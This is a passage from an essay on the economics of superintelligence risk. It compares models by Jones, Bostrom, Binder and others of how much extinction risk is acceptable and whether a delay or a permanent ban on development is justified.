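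Longer lives raise the risk people will accept because extra years, unlike extra consumption, stay valuable even to someone who is already rich. When AI halves the death rate in the model, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, and people with γ = 2 accept a 29% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%. The economic case for taking a large risk with superintelligence therefore depends mostly on medical advances that extend life.

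Each of Jones's cutoffs is the value of *b* in the test above for a permanent ban that works perfectly, since the cutoff measures how much of a good future people give up by never building the AI. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* finds that accounting for growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people would reject this assumption, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

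### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later considered what a country should spend while development continues. He points out that at the usual American figure of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most of the cases he modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile even when he gave no weight to future generations.

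Jones also compares this with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

For the United States, 5% of GDP is about $1.5 trillion a year, nearly twice what the five biggest technology companies will invest in 2026. A 1% risk could therefore justify giving up a great deal of money. But these figures estimate the value of safety without showing how much a ban would reduce the risk. If spending the same money on alignment research would reduce it more, the figures are a reason to fund the research instead.

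### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, now gives the fullest argument that delaying superintelligence would cause deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model counts only people who are already alive, who have 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

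(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

Few people would take such a gamble. Bostrom himself doubts that many would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His result also depends on counting a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 97% cutoff falls to about 44%.

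The choice is also rarely between now and never. If safety research lowers the risk each year, there is a best moment to launch, when the risk has fallen to:

acceptable risk = (*d* − *a*) ÷ (*d* + *r*)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates that if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is immediately when the starting risk is 5%, after eight months when it is 20%, and after nine years when it is 50%.

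Those waits are short partly because Bostrom simplified the death rate. To give everyone 40 more years on average, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, whatever their age. That would be 560,000 deaths a day. The real figure is 170,000, or about 0.76% of people a year, because most people alive today are decades from old age. With the real rate in his formula, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 6%. Someone who starts at 20% risk should wait about 11 years, and someone who starts at 10% should wait nearly five years instead of launching immediately. The true waits are slightly shorter because people would grow older in the meantime.

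In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach, calling it accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious than the label suggests. He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system worth testing, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

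The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a few companies would choose superintelligence for everyone, and everyone would share the result. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since a dying person of 80 has much less to lose than a healthy person of 20. He thinks giving extra weight to the sick and the poor favors moving sooner.

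### How much legal AI could still deliver

Both economic arguments compare superintelligence with a world that offers few other benefits. But if a ban exempted other AI, existing and narrow models could still help find new drugs.

Suppose, in Jones's model, that γ is 2 and superintelligence would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate. If legal AI achieved half of that fall in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 29% to 18.5%. If legal AI achieved all of it, the highest acceptable risk would be about 4%, even with growth still at 2%. Faster growth alone makes much less difference. If legal AI doubled growth to 4% but saved no lives, the highest acceptable risk would drop only to about 27%.

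The harm a ban would do depends above all on whether medical progress requires superintelligence, which nobody knows. Existing models may speed up the search for drugs, but Bostrom notes that clinical trials would still take years, which limits what any AI short of superintelligence can do quickly. Superintelligence might face some of the same delays, in which case a ban would do less harm than he assumes. He agrees that effective anti-aging treatments from another source could justify waiting much longer. He writes that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence.

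The wording of the ban matters here too, since a limit low enough to catch protein-design models would raise *b*.

The next table applies the test to these costs. As before, it assumes that a ban halves the risk and adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. The costs of delay include every death during the wait, on the assumption that superintelligence would have prevented them all. The costs of permanent bans come from Jones's model with γ at 2.

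| Ban | Other costs (*b*) | Risk needed to justify it (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| No other costs | 0 | 2% |
| Five-year delay | 4% | 10% |
| Ten-year delay | 8% | 18% |
| Permanent, gives up faster growth | 4.9% | 12% |
| Permanent, also gives up a halved death rate | 29% | 60% |
| Permanent, but legal AI achieves half the fall in deaths | 18.5% | 39% |

The table counts all the benefits of superintelligence as lost under a ban. This may overstate the loss if a ban removes only half the risk because someone builds superintelligence anyway, since people could then still get some of the benefits. Even so, someone who puts the risk at 10% could support a ban of about five years but would struggle to justify a permanent one, unless they doubted that superintelligence would do much for medicine.

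### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculation so far counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation. Suppose humanity would otherwise last for another 100 generations of the present size. If today's people lose 8% of their prospects through a ten-year delay, that loss is only about 0.08% of everything at stake, and the risk needed to justify the delay falls from 18% to just over 2%. The harm from a nuclear war from which humanity recovered would also be a smaller share of the total, which would lower the figure further.

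Waiting still has a cost on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, balances the two dangers. For small risks, his rule is roughly to wait until:

AI risk × yearly rate of improvement = yearly risk of extinction from other causes

If research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, developers should wait until the AI risk falls to 1%. If the risk starts at 10%, they would wait about 22 years, compared with about five if only the lives of existing people count. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

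Concern for the future can strengthen or weaken the case for a permanent ban, because later generations would also go without whatever superintelligence offered. Jones tests this by discounting the future less. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would benefit. Giving weight to the future therefore strengthens the case for a ban that ends when the problem is solved, but can badly weaken the case for a permanent one.

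Voters may not want their governments to give full weight to every future generation. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a government that did so would have to cut the risk of extinction even if this required extreme sacrifices from people now, and that a democracy can't adopt such a policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what citizens would pay for their own safety, is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.
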